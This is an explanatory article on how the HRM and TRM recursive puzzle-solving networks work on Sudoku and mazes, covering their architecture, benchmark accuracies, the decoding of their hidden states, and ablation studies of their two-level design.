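# What the intermediate states of recursive puzzle-solving models reveal about how they solve

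## What are these models, and what puzzles do they solve?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) are small neural networks that solve hard logic puzzles, mainly Sudokus and mazes, by running the same few layers repeatedly. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, built HRM in 2025. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, simplified it to make TRM the same year. HRM has 27 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the main versions of TRM have 5 to 7 million, while large language models have billions.

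A language model facing a hard problem usually writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. The text is an imperfect guide to what the model computed, but a reader can search it for the step that went wrong. HRM and TRM take in a puzzle and output a finished grid without writing any steps. Their intermediate work happens in hidden states, which are arrays of numbers that a network computes for its own later use, with no labels saying what they mean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose this design deliberately in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. They describe chain of thought as "a crutch, not a satisfactory solution", because it needs a lot of training data, takes many words and can fail on a single bad step. This left nobody knowing what procedure the trained network followed. Wang and colleagues raised that question, made a first attempt to answer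 it by turning some intermediate states into grids, and left a definitive answer to later work.

Sapient has since applied the design to HRM-Text, a language model of about one billion parameters, according to an admiring article in the Chinese technology press, 量子位's *HuggingFace CEO力荐，Bengio团队也押注* (2026). Sudokus and mazes are still better for studying the design, because every cell of the answer can be checked.

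### How HRM computes an answer

HRM treats a Sudoku as a sequence of 81 symbols and a 30×30 maze as a sequence of 900. It represents each symbol by a vector of 512 numbers, so a hidden state has one vector per cell, plus some extra vectors that don't correspond to any cell. The networks that update these vectors are made of Transformer blocks, the standard components of language models. In each block, self-attention updates each cell's vector with a weighted mixture of the other cells' vectors, which lets a 5 in one corner affect the rest of its row. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector on its own.

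What sets HRM apart from an ordinary Transformer is recurrence: the output of a network goes back into the same network as input. HRM keeps two hidden states, a low-level state $z_L$ and a high-level state $z_H$, and has a separate network for updating each, $f_L$ and $f_H$. A third array, $\tilde{x}$, holds the puzzle and stays constant. With an arrow meaning "is replaced by", the updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\, z_H,\, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{at every step}$$

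$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\, z_L) \quad \text{after every } T \text{ steps.}$$

The low-level state changes at every step, while the high-level state changes only once every $T$ steps. A cycle consists of $T$ low-level updates followed by one high-level update. (In Wang and colleagues' formula, $f_H$ takes the low-level state from one step earlier. The description here follows their accompanying text and Jolicoeur-Martineau's later version of the procedure, where $f_H$ uses the state at the end of the cycle.) After $N$ cycles, an output layer turns $z_H$ into an answer.

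Wang and colleagues based the arrangement on the brain, where slow regions seem to guide faster ones. They describe the high-level network as responsible for "slow, abstract planning" and the low-level one for rapid, detailed computation. The equations don't specify these roles, and the two networks have the same architecture and size. But the low-level state receives the puzzle directly, while the high-level state changes less often and is the only one passed to the output layer. Experiments are needed to show whether training turned these differences into a division between planning and execution.

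The general formula allows any number of steps. In HRM's actual puzzle experiments both numbers were two, as Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, points out, and one full forward pass, or segment, goes like this:

1. The input layer converts the puzzle into $\tilde{x}$. In the first segment $z_L$ and $z_H$ start from random vectors that stay the same for every puzzle. In later segments they start from wherever the previous segment left them.
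2. $f_L$ updates the low-level state twice, each time from the sum $z_L + z_H + \tilde{x}$.
3. $f_H$ updates the high-level state once, from the sum $z_L + z_H$. That completes a cycle.
4. The model runs a second cycle in the same way.
5. The output layer gives every possible symbol in every cell a probability, computed from $z_H$, and the likeliest symbol in each cell becomes the answer.

A segment therefore takes six network calls. Each network has four layers, so a segment applies 24 layers, and the model runs up to 16 segments on one puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau puts the total effective depth at 384 layers, although the model stores only eight.

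HRM was designed for depth. When Wang and colleagues tried ordinary Transformers on Sudoku, widening the network did not help, and adding layers helped only at first. An eight-layer Transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same 1,000 hard Sudokus, solved none of the test puzzles, and it solved 16.9% when trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

### How training shapes the states

HRM is trained with deep supervision. After every segment, training compares the decoded answer with the true solution, computes an error and adjusts the weights. The next segment starts from the same hidden states, but training treats them as fixed numbers, so the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each weight) doesn't pass back into earlier segments. This takes much less memory than judging only the answer after the sixteenth segment and sending the correction back through all 384 layers. To save more memory,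 HRM sends the gradient within a segment through only the last update of each state, an approximation that assumes the states are close to a fixed point.

Deep supervision affects how the model's intermediate states can be interpreted. It trains the network to take whatever states it receives and produce the complete correct answer at once. It doesn't train the network to produce a partial solution after segment three or a plan after segment one. It also directly trains the high-level state at the end of each segment to be readable through the output layer. The high-level state in the middle of a segment gets no such training, and the low-level state never passes through that layer on its own. A grid decoded from the end of a segment is therefore much safer evidence than one decoded from anywhere else.

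The other trained output is the halting head, a single linear layer that takes $z_H$ at the end of a segment and estimates whether to stop. In HRM it produces two numbers between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. Wang and colleagues trained them by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the expected reward of each available action. The target for halting is 1 if every cell of the current answer is right and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two estimates after the next segment, except at the segment limit, where it is the halting estimate alone. The model stops when the halting estimate exceeds the continuing one, provided it has run a minimum number of segments. That minimum is usually one, but training sometimes picks a higher one at random so that the model is also trained on long runs.

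The halting head is mainly used to save training time by moving on from puzzles the model already answers correctly. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that training on the Sudokus averages fewer than two segments per puzzle, so late segments presumably get little practice, mostly on puzzles the model has not yet solved. At test time all 16 segments run, and studies of the hidden states tend to run them all too. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, switched off early stopping and followed the first 500 test Sudokus through all 16 segments. Even with early stopping off, researchers can use the halting head's output as the model's own estimate of whether it has the answer.

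### What TRM changed

TRM keeps HRM's two states, deep supervision and limit of 16 segments, but drops most of the rest. It replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. This network can update both states with the same weights because the sum it takes as input includes the puzzle only when it updates the low-level state. Each cycle has six low-level updates instead of HRM's two, and each segment has three cycles instead of two. That gives 21 network calls and 42 layers per segment.

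TRM is also trained differently from HRM. The first two cycles of a segment run without gradients, and the gradient then passes through all seven calls of the third. Jolicoeur-Martineau doubted that HRM's states converge closely enough to justify its gradient shortcut, and passing the gradient through a whole cycle removes the need to assume that they do. TRM's halting head estimates only whether the current answer is exactly right, which avoids the extra forward pass that HRM needs to compute its target for continuing. TRM also answers with a running average of its weights, which makes training on so few examples more stable.

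TRM has two versions. One uses self-attention, as HRM does. The other replaces it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that mixes information across cells in a learned pattern based on their positions, without comparing their contents. This suits Sudoku, where the same cells always constrain one another, but mazes have no such regularity because the walls are in different places in each one.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also renamed the states, viewing $z_H$ as simply the current answer in encoded form and $z_L$ as the working behind it. The letters for the loop counts changed meaning too. $T$ counts low-level updates in the HRM paper and cycles in the TRM paper. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) and *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) both give the following correspondence between the two notations.

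| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| High-level state, from which the answer comes | $z_H$ | $y$ |
| Low-level state, updated more often | $z_L$ | $z$ |
| Low-level updates per cycle | $T = 2$ | $n = 6$ |
| Cycles per segment | $N = 2$ | $T = 3$ |
| Name for a segment | segment | supervision step |
| Most segments per puzzle | 16 | 16 |
| Networks | two, four layers each | one, two layers |
| Network calls per segment | 6 | 21 |
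| Reach of the gradient | last update of each state | the whole last cycle |
| Halting head | estimates for halting and continuing | estimate that the answer is right |

### The two puzzle sets

Wang and colleagues assembled Sudoku-Extreme because the usual collections were too easy. They pooled about 1.15 million easy puzzles with 3.1 million that Sudoku enthusiasts regard as very hard, and set aside a tenth (422,786 puzzles) for testing. They made sure that no test puzzle is a training puzzle with its digits swapped or its rows shuffled. The standard training set is 1,000 puzzles from this pool, and training turns each into 1,000 equivalent versions using the same kinds of swaps and shuffles. Each test puzzle has one solution, and an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right.

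One measure of difficulty is how often tdoku, a conventional solving program, backtracks. It eliminates digits by logic for as long as it can, then guesses a digit and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. It backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme, but only 0.45 times on Sudoku-Bench, which includes hand-made puzzles. Sudoku-Bench is also easier for the neural models. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tested two TRM-type models on 100 Sudoku-Bench puzzles. Both solved all 100 within 16 segments, and the MLP version solved 66 in the first segment.

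The figure of 22 counts the guesses made by one program, tdoku, with its own set of deductions. It shows that simple elimination is not enough to solve these puzzles, but not that every successful solver has to search, since a network might have picked up patterns that tdoku lacks.

Maze-Hard consists of 30×30 grids with walls, a start and a goal. The task is to mark a shortest route from start to goal. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps, with 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

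Maze scoring has a flaw that affects any conclusion drawn from mazes. Wang and colleagues define a correct answer as any valid shortest path, but the scoring for HRM and TRM accepts only the one path stored in the dataset, and most mazes have many paths of the same length. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) gives a range of ten thousand to ten billion per maze. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) shows two different 111-step routes through the same maze, only one of which the benchmark accepts.

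How much a model's score drops when only the stored path counts as correct depends on how the model was trained. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) retrained both models and scored them against the stored path and then against any shortest path. Accepting any shortest path raised their best TRM from 84.5% to 91.9% and their best HRM from 16.7% to 84.6%. That HRM had trained on rotated and mirrored copies of the mazes. Glass and colleagues explain that the program that produced the stored paths used a fixed rule to choose between equally short routes. When a maze and its path are rotated together, the path no longer follows that rule, so the model learns from labels that contradict the test set. In their runs, training on such copies lowered TRM's score from 84.6% to 11.7%. When they recomputed the paths after each rotation, TRM reached 94.5% at its best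 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from some point in training).

A maze decoded from a hidden state may disagree with the label and still be a correct solution. If a model switches between two equally short routes from one segment to the next, it will seem to lose and regain accuracy even though both routes are correct. Some recent work avoids this problem by using a newer set of 30×30 mazes that each have exactly one shortest path. Sudoku-Extreme never had the problem, which is a good reason to give its results more weight.

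### Accuracy in 2025 and now

These are the exact accuracies published in 2025 by Jolicoeur-Martineau, who took the figures for HRM and the plain Transformer from Wang and colleagues. The maze column uses the strict single-path score.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, one pass | 27M | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM with self-attention | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% |
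| TRM with MLP | 5M (Sudoku), 19M (maze) | 87.4% | 0.0% |

The scores of 87.4% on Sudoku and 85.3% on mazes that often appear in summaries of TRM come from two different models. The MLP version achieved the Sudoku score but solved no mazes. Findings about "TRM" on Sudoku and on mazes may therefore concern networks that move information between cells in quite different ways. The "near-perfect" Sudoku accuracy that Wang and colleagues also mention comes from HRM trained on the full 3.8 million puzzles rather than 1,000.

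Later groups have roughly reproduced the numbers, but their results vary. Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained both models in a common set-up and got 50.0% and 71.1% for HRM on the two benchmarks, against 87.4% and 80.0% for TRM. Davis and colleagues tested a public reproduction of TRM on Sudoku and measured 79.5%. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's performance peaks during training and then deteriorates. Their two Sudoku runs averaged 88.3% at the best checkpoint and 77.3% at the end. Two studies can therefore both examine a faithful TRM whose failure rates are quite different.

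Newer results have long since beaten the 2025 figures. Glass and colleagues report that a method that runs many noisy copies of TRM in parallel and picks among them with the halting head reaches 98.75% on Sudoku-Extreme, and that a related diffusion-based model reaches 99.90%. Davis and colleagues' model, with 800,000 parameters, solves 99.999% of the Sudokus when allowed to search long enough, and a larger version solves 99.8% of the mazes when any shortest path is accepted. General language models have also improved. In April 2026, the three that Davis and colleagues tried solved none of 200 puzzles from either set. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a sample of 50 Sudokus and 26% of 50 mazes, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% and 26%.

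Some models solve puzzles better than HRM and TRM, but they don't settle how HRM and TRM work. The best of them, Davis and colleagues' model, is accurate partly because it passes an explicit list of the digits still possible in each cell from one step to the next. When deduction stalls, it picks a cell and guesses. Anyone can read its progress from the list, whereas HRM and TRM pass along arrays of 512 numbers per cell, which are hard to interpret.

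### Four readings of what happens in between

Researchers have proposed four broad accounts of what those arrays are doing. Wang and colleagues favour hierarchical planning or search, in which the high-level state sets the strategy, the low-level state carries it out, and on Sudoku the model tries possibilities and backs out of dead ends much as tdoku does. If so, the two states should hold different kinds of information, and the decoded grids should show the model trying something and then retracting it. Jolicoeur-Martineau describes step-by-step refinement, in which the model holds a complete draft answer from early on and corrects it with each pass. This account predicts that errors shrink fairly steadily, and it doesn't require a plan. A third account treats solving as movement towards a fixed point, a state that the next update leaves unchanged. The model finishes when its states stop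 moving, and it fails when they stop at a point that decodes to a wrong grid. Wang and colleagues also propose a version of this account, in which the low-level state settles within each cycle until the high-level state sets it moving again. The fourth account is guessing, which Ren and Liu raise in a 2026 paper on HRM, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* On this view, the model reaches a candidate answer almost at once, and whether it is right depends largely on luck, such as where the states happened to start. Sudden jumps to the solution would fit this account, as would outcomes that flip under a small disturbance. The accounts overlap, because a model can refine an answer until nothing remains to correct and so reach a fixed point, and a guess may just be whichever fixed point lies nearest. Evidence that the states settle therefore cannot distinguish refinement from guessing.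 Search and steady refinement are easier to tell apart, since a solver that searches must sometimes discard work that looked right.

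## How are the hidden states decoded, and what do the decoded grids show?

The most direct way to look inside HRM or TRM is to stop it partway through a puzzle, pass a hidden state through the model's own output layer and look at the resulting grid. Researchers who study language models call this technique the logit lens. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes it as passing the internal state after each layer through the network's final layer to get the model's "current best guess" at that depth. The technique suits Sudoku because the guess is a 9×9 grid that anyone can check against the rules.

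The drawback is that the output layer gives every symbol a score for any vector. A state that stores its information in some other form therefore also produces a grid, and nothing in the grid shows that the reading is meaningless. The value of a decoded grid depends on which state it came from, when that state was taken, and what happened to it before it reached the output layer.

### Two decoding procedures

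Jolicoeur-Martineau decodes a state directly:

1. Stop the model at a chosen moment and copy the state.
2. Multiply each cell's vector by the output layer's weights, $W$. This gives a score for every symbol, which in Sudoku means the digits 1 to 9 and the blank.
3. In each cell, keep the symbol with the highest score.

If $z_j$ is the vector for cell $j$, the decoded symbol is

$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_s \,(W z_j)_s$$

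where arg max picks the symbol $s$ with the largest score.

The output layer decodes each cell independently, so it can put two 5s in the same row. Any coordination between cells has to happen earlier, in the layers that update the states. The decoded grid keeps only the top symbol for each cell, so a cell where 4 scores slightly higher than 7 looks the same as one where 4 is almost certain.

An experiment in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* gives an idea of how much a decoded grid can hide. It ran a self-attention TRM for its usual 16 segments, kept the few highest-scoring digits in each blank cell, and used an ordinary backtracking program to look for a combination that obeys the rules. Keeping two or three digits per cell hardly helped, but keeping four raised the share of solved puzzles by 22.3 percentage points. Much of this gain is due to the program, which would solve every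 puzzle without TRM if it could choose from all nine digits. But each puzzle has only one solution, so the program can succeed only if the correct digit is among the four kept in every blank cell. For more than a fifth of the puzzles, the decoded grid was therefore wrong even though the correct digit ranked in the top four in every blank cell.

Wang and colleagues decode HRM differently. At each low-level step $i$ they take both states, put them through one extra update by the high-level network, and decode the result:

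$$\bar{z}^{\,i} = f_H(z_H^i,\, z_L^i), \qquad \bar{y}^{\,i} = f_O(\bar{z}^{\,i})$$

Here $f_O$ is the output layer. The extra update serves only to make the picture.

The high-level state stays constant within a cycle, so decoding it directly would give the same grid after every low-level step. The low-level state has no decoder of its own. The extra update makes each decoded grid reflect the latest low-level step.

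The drawback is that the picture shows what HRM would answer if it updated its high-level state now, rather than what either state holds. The high-level network mixes information between all the cells, so it can repair, complete or spoil a grid. A neat outline in the picture may have existed in $z_H$ already, or only in $z_L$, or in neither until the extra update combined them. HRM also never makes this extra update in a normal run. Halfway through a cycle, the update comes too early, because the model would first update the low-level state again. At the end of a cycle, it follows the regular high-level update, so the picture results from two high-level updates in a row.

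### One solved Sudoku, decoded from both states

Jolicoeur-Martineau's case for reading $z_H$ as the current answer rests partly on a worked example from Sudoku-Extreme. It has 25 given digits (clues) and 56 empty cells, and the TRM paper prints it next to its solution and the grids decoded from the two states. The grid decoded from $z_H$ is identical to the solution. The grid decoded from $z_L$ looks nothing like one, as the seventh row shows:

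| | Seventh row |
|---|---|
| Puzzle | · · · · · 9 · · 4 |
| Solution | 8 7 3 1 5 9 6 2 4 |
| Decoded $z_H$ | 8 7 3 1 5 9 6 2 4 |
| Decoded $z_L$ | 3 3 3 6 5 · 6 6 4 |

This row contains three 3s and three 6s, and the eighth column of the same grid contains six 6s. The digits 3, 4, 5 and 6 make up most of the grid, 2 doesn't occur, and about 18 cells decode to a blank. So $z_L$ isn't a candidate solution in the encoding that the output layer reads.

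About 24 of the decoded grid's 81 cells match the solution. Scattering the same digits over the grid at random would produce about seven matches, since each digit fills a ninth of the solution, so the decoded grid isn't noise. Of the matches, 23 are among the 56 cells the model had to fill in, and only one is among the 25 clues.

From this example Jolicoeur-Martineau concludes that $z_H$ is "simply the current (embedded) solution", while $z_L$ is working material that becomes a solution only when the next high-level update uses it. Deep supervision almost guarantees the claim about $z_H$, so a correct grid there mainly confirms that the model solved the puzzle. The grid from $z_L$ is more informative, but it comes from one puzzle at one moment, and the caption identifies the network only as "a pretrained model", so it could be either HRM or TRM.

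### The same states at other moments

Decodes from earlier in a run complicate the picture. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) decoded both states of a publicly released TRM working on a Sudoku, at the end of each of the three cycles in the first segment.

After the first cycle, $z_L$ decodes to a 5 in all 81 cells, and the high-level state decodes to a mix of 5s, 3s and 2s. After the second cycle, both grids contain the full range of digits. After the third, which ends the segment, both look like nearly finished boards and agree in most cells. The high-level grid still breaks the rules. One of its rows reads 2 6 2 4 9 7 3 8 1, with two 2s and no 5, and several other rows also repeat one digit.

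Jolicoeur-Martineau's division of roles between $z_H$ and $z_L$ therefore needs qualifying. After one cycle $z_H$ is not yet a draft answer, and after three cycles $z_L$ decodes to something much like one. The first finding is not very surprising, since training never pushes $z_H$ to be readable in the middle of a segment.

The readable $z_L$ is more surprising, but the design may also explain it. TRM's single network computes each new $z_H$ from the sum of $z_L$ and the old $z_H$. Glass and colleagues note that the network's blocks are residual, so each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. If $z_L$ already holds a digit in the output layer's code, that digit can pass into $z_H$ almost unchanged, and training may well favour this shortcut. HRM has separate networks for its two states, so a shared code is less likely to develop. This is an inference from the architecture,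 and comparing $z_L$ decodes from the two models over many puzzles would test it.

### Why an unreadable state is not an empty one

The low-level state may contain much of interest even when $z_L$ decodes to a garbled grid. In Sudoku, the output layer computes about ten scores per cell, each a weighted sum of the same 512 numbers, so a cell's vector can change in roughly 500 independent directions without altering any score. Decoding misses anything stored in those directions. This applies to the high-level state as well, so even a perfectly readable $z_H$ may hold far more than the grid it decodes to. The problem is worse for $z_L$, because nothing in training pushed the network to store information in the few directions that the output layer does use.

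The flow of information in the models gives a firmer argument. The puzzle enters only through the low-level update, and $z_H$ starts the same for every puzzle, so anything $z_H$ later contains about a particular Sudoku must have passed through $z_L$. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's example, the high-level grid has all 25 clues right and the low-level grid has one, so the low-level state must have carried the other clues at some stage in a form that the output layer doesn't pick up. The clues also don't need to stay readable there, because the model adds the puzzle again at every low-level update.

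Glass and colleagues built a simplified TRM that creates this situation deliberately. Their model keeps a single state with 512 channels (positions in each cell's vector). Some channels change quickly, while others average over many updates. The network uses all of them, but the output layer receives only the slower half. The fast channels serve as working memory, and their contents can affect the answer only after the network has written them into the slow channels. Decoding this model through its output layer would therefore miss the fast half of the state, even though the answer depends on it.

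Other methods confirm that HRM's low-level state holds substantial information when the model solves Sudoku. A simple classifier trained on $z_L$ detects rule violations about as accurately as one trained on $z_H$, according to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, and setting $z_L$ to zero throughout a run lowers the model's accuracy considerably. The garbled grid is evidence only that, in one trained network at one moment, the low-level state did not hold a candidate answer in the form the output layer decodes.

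### What HRM's authors saw in mazes

Wang and colleagues published a sequence of decoded grids for each of HRM's three kinds of task, all made with the extra high-level update. In the maze sequence, blue cells mark the predicted path. According to their description, HRM at first seems to explore several paths at once, then drops blocked or inefficient routes, builds a rough outline of the solution and refines it over several more steps.

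A decoded grid can show several paths because the model is uncertain about the route, even if it isn't exploring several paths. The output layer selects the most likely symbol for each cell separately. If the hidden states have narrowed the answer to a handful of routes without settling on one, the grid will show the stretches that most of these routes share. Where the routes diverge, it may show pieces of several or a gap. Such near-ties can arise because some mazes in the benchmark have more than one correct route.

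The pruning that Wang and colleagues describe resembles dead-end filling more than depth-first search. Dead-end filling is a standard way of solving mazes that starts with every open cell and repeatedly removes cells that lead nowhere, whereas depth-first search follows one corridor to its end before trying another. A network that updates all 900 cells at once is well suited to a parallel procedure like dead-end filling. Pictures alone don't establish that HRM uses it, but one further test would be to check whether the model removes cells in the order that dead-end filling would.

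*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* decoded HRM's high-level state at the end of every segment and counted how many grids contained a valid path, meaning one that joins start and goal without crossing a wall or branching. The share was 24.7% after the first segment and 88.7% after the second, and then levelled off near 93%. So for most mazes, any exploring and pruning is over within two segments, or four high-level updates, and Wang and colleagues' finer time steps are the right ones for observing it. The counts also show that the model does not typically need a long series of refinements to reach a valid route, even if their published maze has one.

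Miyanishi and Morimura compared the decoded outputs of HRM and TRM at the start of a run, after one segment, and at the end. In their reading, the grids after the first segment already contain much of the structure of the final solution, in both models and on all three kinds of task. The movement of the hidden states fits with this on mazes, where the change per segment falls steeply after the first. On Sudoku, the change falls over several segments.

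For Sudoku, though, "much of the structure" is easy to get right. In the comparison in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a plain Transformer with no recurrence gets about 61% of the cells right on Sudoku-Extreme, counting the clues, but solves almost none of the puzzles. A grid that resembles the solution after one segment is therefore what any reasonably trained network of this kind would produce, and it reveals little about how the model handles the remaining cells, which are the hard part of these puzzles.

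### Does the Sudoku sequence look like a search?

Wang and colleagues' Sudoku grids show the clues in bold, cells that break a rule in red, and cells that changed since the previous step in grey. They make the stronger suggestion that this sequence resembles depth-first search. HRM appears to try possible solutions and backtrack when it reaches a dead end. They present this as tentative, noting that "a definitive answer lies beyond our current scope".

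Depth-first search follows a definite procedure, so we can work out what traces it would leave. A solver picks an empty cell, commits to one digit and follows the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, it goes back to the last choice and tries another digit. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* generates training data with a solver of this type, which guesses only when two rules of deduction no longer help. The solver records every digit it places and marks where branches begin and where they fail.

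A sequence of grids from such a solver would have these properties:

- The clues never change.
- Between a guess and its failure, the solver only adds digits.
- After a contradiction, every digit placed since the last guess disappears at once, and the grid is exactly what it was before the guess.
- The solver doesn't try the failed digit in that cell again until it has changed an earlier choice.

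HRM's decoded grids can't be expected to match this list in full, because training rewards a complete grid after every segment. Leaving an uncertain cell blank earns no reward, so backtracking would not appear as a group of emptied cells. It could still appear as a return to an earlier set of digits.

The clues provide a cleaner test of whether the decoded grids show a search. A search program keeps the clues fixed, and all its deductions depend on them. Ren and Liu point out that HRM's design doesn't protect the clues in the output, and that in extreme cases the model overwrites them. The decoded grid therefore isn't the board of a faithful depth-first search, although the network could still be searching internally, since the puzzle stays available as a separate input.

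The number of cells that change together also matters. In Miyanishi and Morimura's TRM example, nearly the whole high-level grid changes between the first cycle and the second, from a scatter of three digits to a varied board. A solver that commits to one cell at a time would not produce that. But a large change doesn't rule out search on its own, because a single good guess can settle dozens of other cells by deduction. If one step of the model covered a guess and all its consequences, the changed cells would have to follow from that guess, which one can check by making the same guess in an ordinary solver and comparing the results.

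HRM's small number of steps also limits how far its process can be interpreted as search. tdoku backtracks 22 times on average on these puzzles, which is more than HRM could do in its 16 segments if it backtracked once per segment. HRM makes 32 high-level updates over those segments, so one backtrack per update would just about fit. The comparison is rough, because a minority of very hard puzzles may raise the average and HRM solves only about half of the test set. Still, a search that needed about as many backtracks as tdoku would have to backtrack within segments or explore several possibilities in parallel, and parallel exploration is no longer depth-first search.

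Local repair could also look much the same as trial and retraction. A solver using this method keeps a full grid at all times and repeatedly changes digits that clash with others. It may enter a digit, remove it when a neighbouring cell changes, and later put it back. Because the solver never stored an earlier position to return to, this is much closer to the refinement that Jolicoeur-Martineau describes than to a search. To tell local repair from search, researchers would have to test over many puzzles whether a retreat restores an earlier grid more often than expected by chance. Wang and colleagues give a selected example but no such count.

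Some retractions may come from slight movements of the state rather than changes of plan, because a slight movement is enough to swap two digits with nearly equal scores in the decoded grid. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* reports that in TRM many segments alter the decoded Sudoku without solving it, and that $z_H$ moves far less in those segments than in the one that produces the solution. A cell that flips from 4 to 7 and back could therefore reflect either a hypothesis that the model tried and rejected or an unresolved near-tie between the two digits.

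The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' view comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. Using the same decoding procedure, they saw HRM improve its ARC grids in small, fairly consistent steps, which they compare to hill-climbing, without the frequent backtracking they report for Sudoku. So the extra high-level update doesn't always create an appearance of backtracking, and HRM does behave differently on Sudoku. But the difference could come from the puzzles. One wrong digit in a Sudoku forces others to be wrong, so a solver that works by local repair would also have to undo more of its work there than on a typical ARC grid.

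The Sudoku sequence shows at least that HRM drops digits it had earlier favoured. This rules out the simplest account, in which the model fills in only what it has deduced with certainty. Depth-first search and local repair both remain possible, but local repair better fits a model that always holds a complete grid and can overwrite its own clues.

Even if the decoded grids matched depth-first search perfectly, they wouldn't prove that HRM searches that way, because HRM never receives its decoded grid back as input. The next update starts from the hidden states, including information that the output layer ignores, so the grids could follow the computation closely or be a loose by-product of it. Miyanishi and Morimura express the same reservation about their own decoded grids, which they call observational. They use the early grids to decide which part of the run to examine more closely, then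 disturb the states to find out which cells influence later updates.

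## Do the models need two levels?

If HRM plans at one level and executes at the other, removing a level should lower its accuracy. Testing this requires an ablation, because decoded grids can't show the effect of removing a level. Researchers remove part of the design, train the altered model from scratch and compare its accuracy with the original's. Some groups have found that the second level adds nothing, while another found that removing it lowers TRM's accuracy by 15 points. The groups disagree mostly because they removed different things.

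### The argument for a slow level and a fast one

Wang and colleagues start from a weakness of ordinary recurrent networks, which tend to settle too early. Each update changes the state less than the one before, and once the state has almost stopped changing, running the network for longer adds little depth in practice.

HRM's use of two speeds is meant to prevent the recurrence from stalling early, through a process the paper calls hierarchical convergence. Within a cycle, $z_H$ stays constant and the low-level state moves towards an equilibrium that depends on it. The high-level network then uses the result to update $z_H$, which shifts the equilibrium, so the low-level state starts moving again. On this account, each high-level update sets a new stage of the strategy, and $N$ cycles of $T$ updates give about $NT$ useful steps, whereas an ordinary recurrent network might stall after $T$.

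In support, Wang and colleagues plotted how far the states move at each step. The low-level state's movement shrinks within each cycle and jumps after each high-level update, while an ordinary recurrent network's state soon almost stops moving. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that the plotted run used seven low-level updates per cycle, whereas the usual two leave the low-level state little time to settle before it restarts. Wang and colleagues also found that training makes the high-level state vary along more dimensions than the low-level one, but they call this evidence correlational and leave open whether the hierarchy is necessary.

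HRM has two modules with their own weights, two states, and two update speeds, and researchers can remove each of these features separately. TRM, for instance, has one module but keeps both states and both speeds. A model could also have a single state in which some numbers change faster than others.

### Removing everything at once

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, deleted HRM's high-level module and doubled the low-level one from four layers to eight, so the total number of layers stayed the same. Their model has one module and one state, which it updates at every step. On Sudoku it performed as well as HRM or slightly better. Training took 1 hour 48 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM.

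They call the result equivalent to a plain eight-layer Transformer. It presumably still ran for repeated segments, because Wang and colleagues trained a one-pass Transformer of that size on 1,000 puzzles and it solved none of the test set. The ARC Prize team, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, had already found that replacing HRM with a Transformer gives a close score on ARC-AGI-1.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang made a broader comparison on Sudoku-Extreme. They took the released HRM and trained four alternatives of similar size on 1,000 puzzles and their shuffled copies, using the same input and output layers:

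- The Recurrent Transformer applies eight layers to a single state and repeats this for 16 steps.
- The Universal Transformer is a weight-sharing variant of the same idea, also with one state.
- The plain Transformer makes one pass through eight layers.
- The GRU, an older kind of recurrent network, reads the puzzle as a sequence. It is recurrent along that sequence, but it doesn't go back over its answer.

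Their main results table covers the four alternatives on 500 test puzzles but leaves out HRM, whose scores appear elsewhere in their appendix and come from different numbers of puzzles. The figures below for the alternatives are from the checkpoint with the highest cell accuracy.

| Model | Parameters | Cell accuracy | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 81.8% (1,000 puzzles) | 46.5% (93 of 200 puzzles) |
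| Recurrent Transformer | 27M | 81.4% | 51.4% |
| Universal Transformer | 28M | 80.7% | 48.4% |
| Plain Transformer | 27M | 61.9% | 0.2% |
| GRU | 25M | 49.6% | 0.0% |

The Recurrent Transformer's five-point lead in exact accuracy could easily be due to chance. With 200 puzzles, HRM's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the Recurrent Transformer's score adds about 2 more. The safe conclusion is that the two models are about equally accurate, although the Recurrent Transformer applies only 128 layers over a full run, a third of HRM's 384.

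The single-state models were unstable, however. The Recurrent Transformer solved 51.4% of the puzzles after epoch 4 but only 25.4% after epoch 6, and the Universal Transformer fell from 48.4% to 9.6% over the same two epochs. Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test puzzles therefore overstates how well both models perform. A comparison of peak scores also leaves out these declines. HRM and TRM deteriorate too when they train for too long, so the results don't establish that the hierarchy protects against this.

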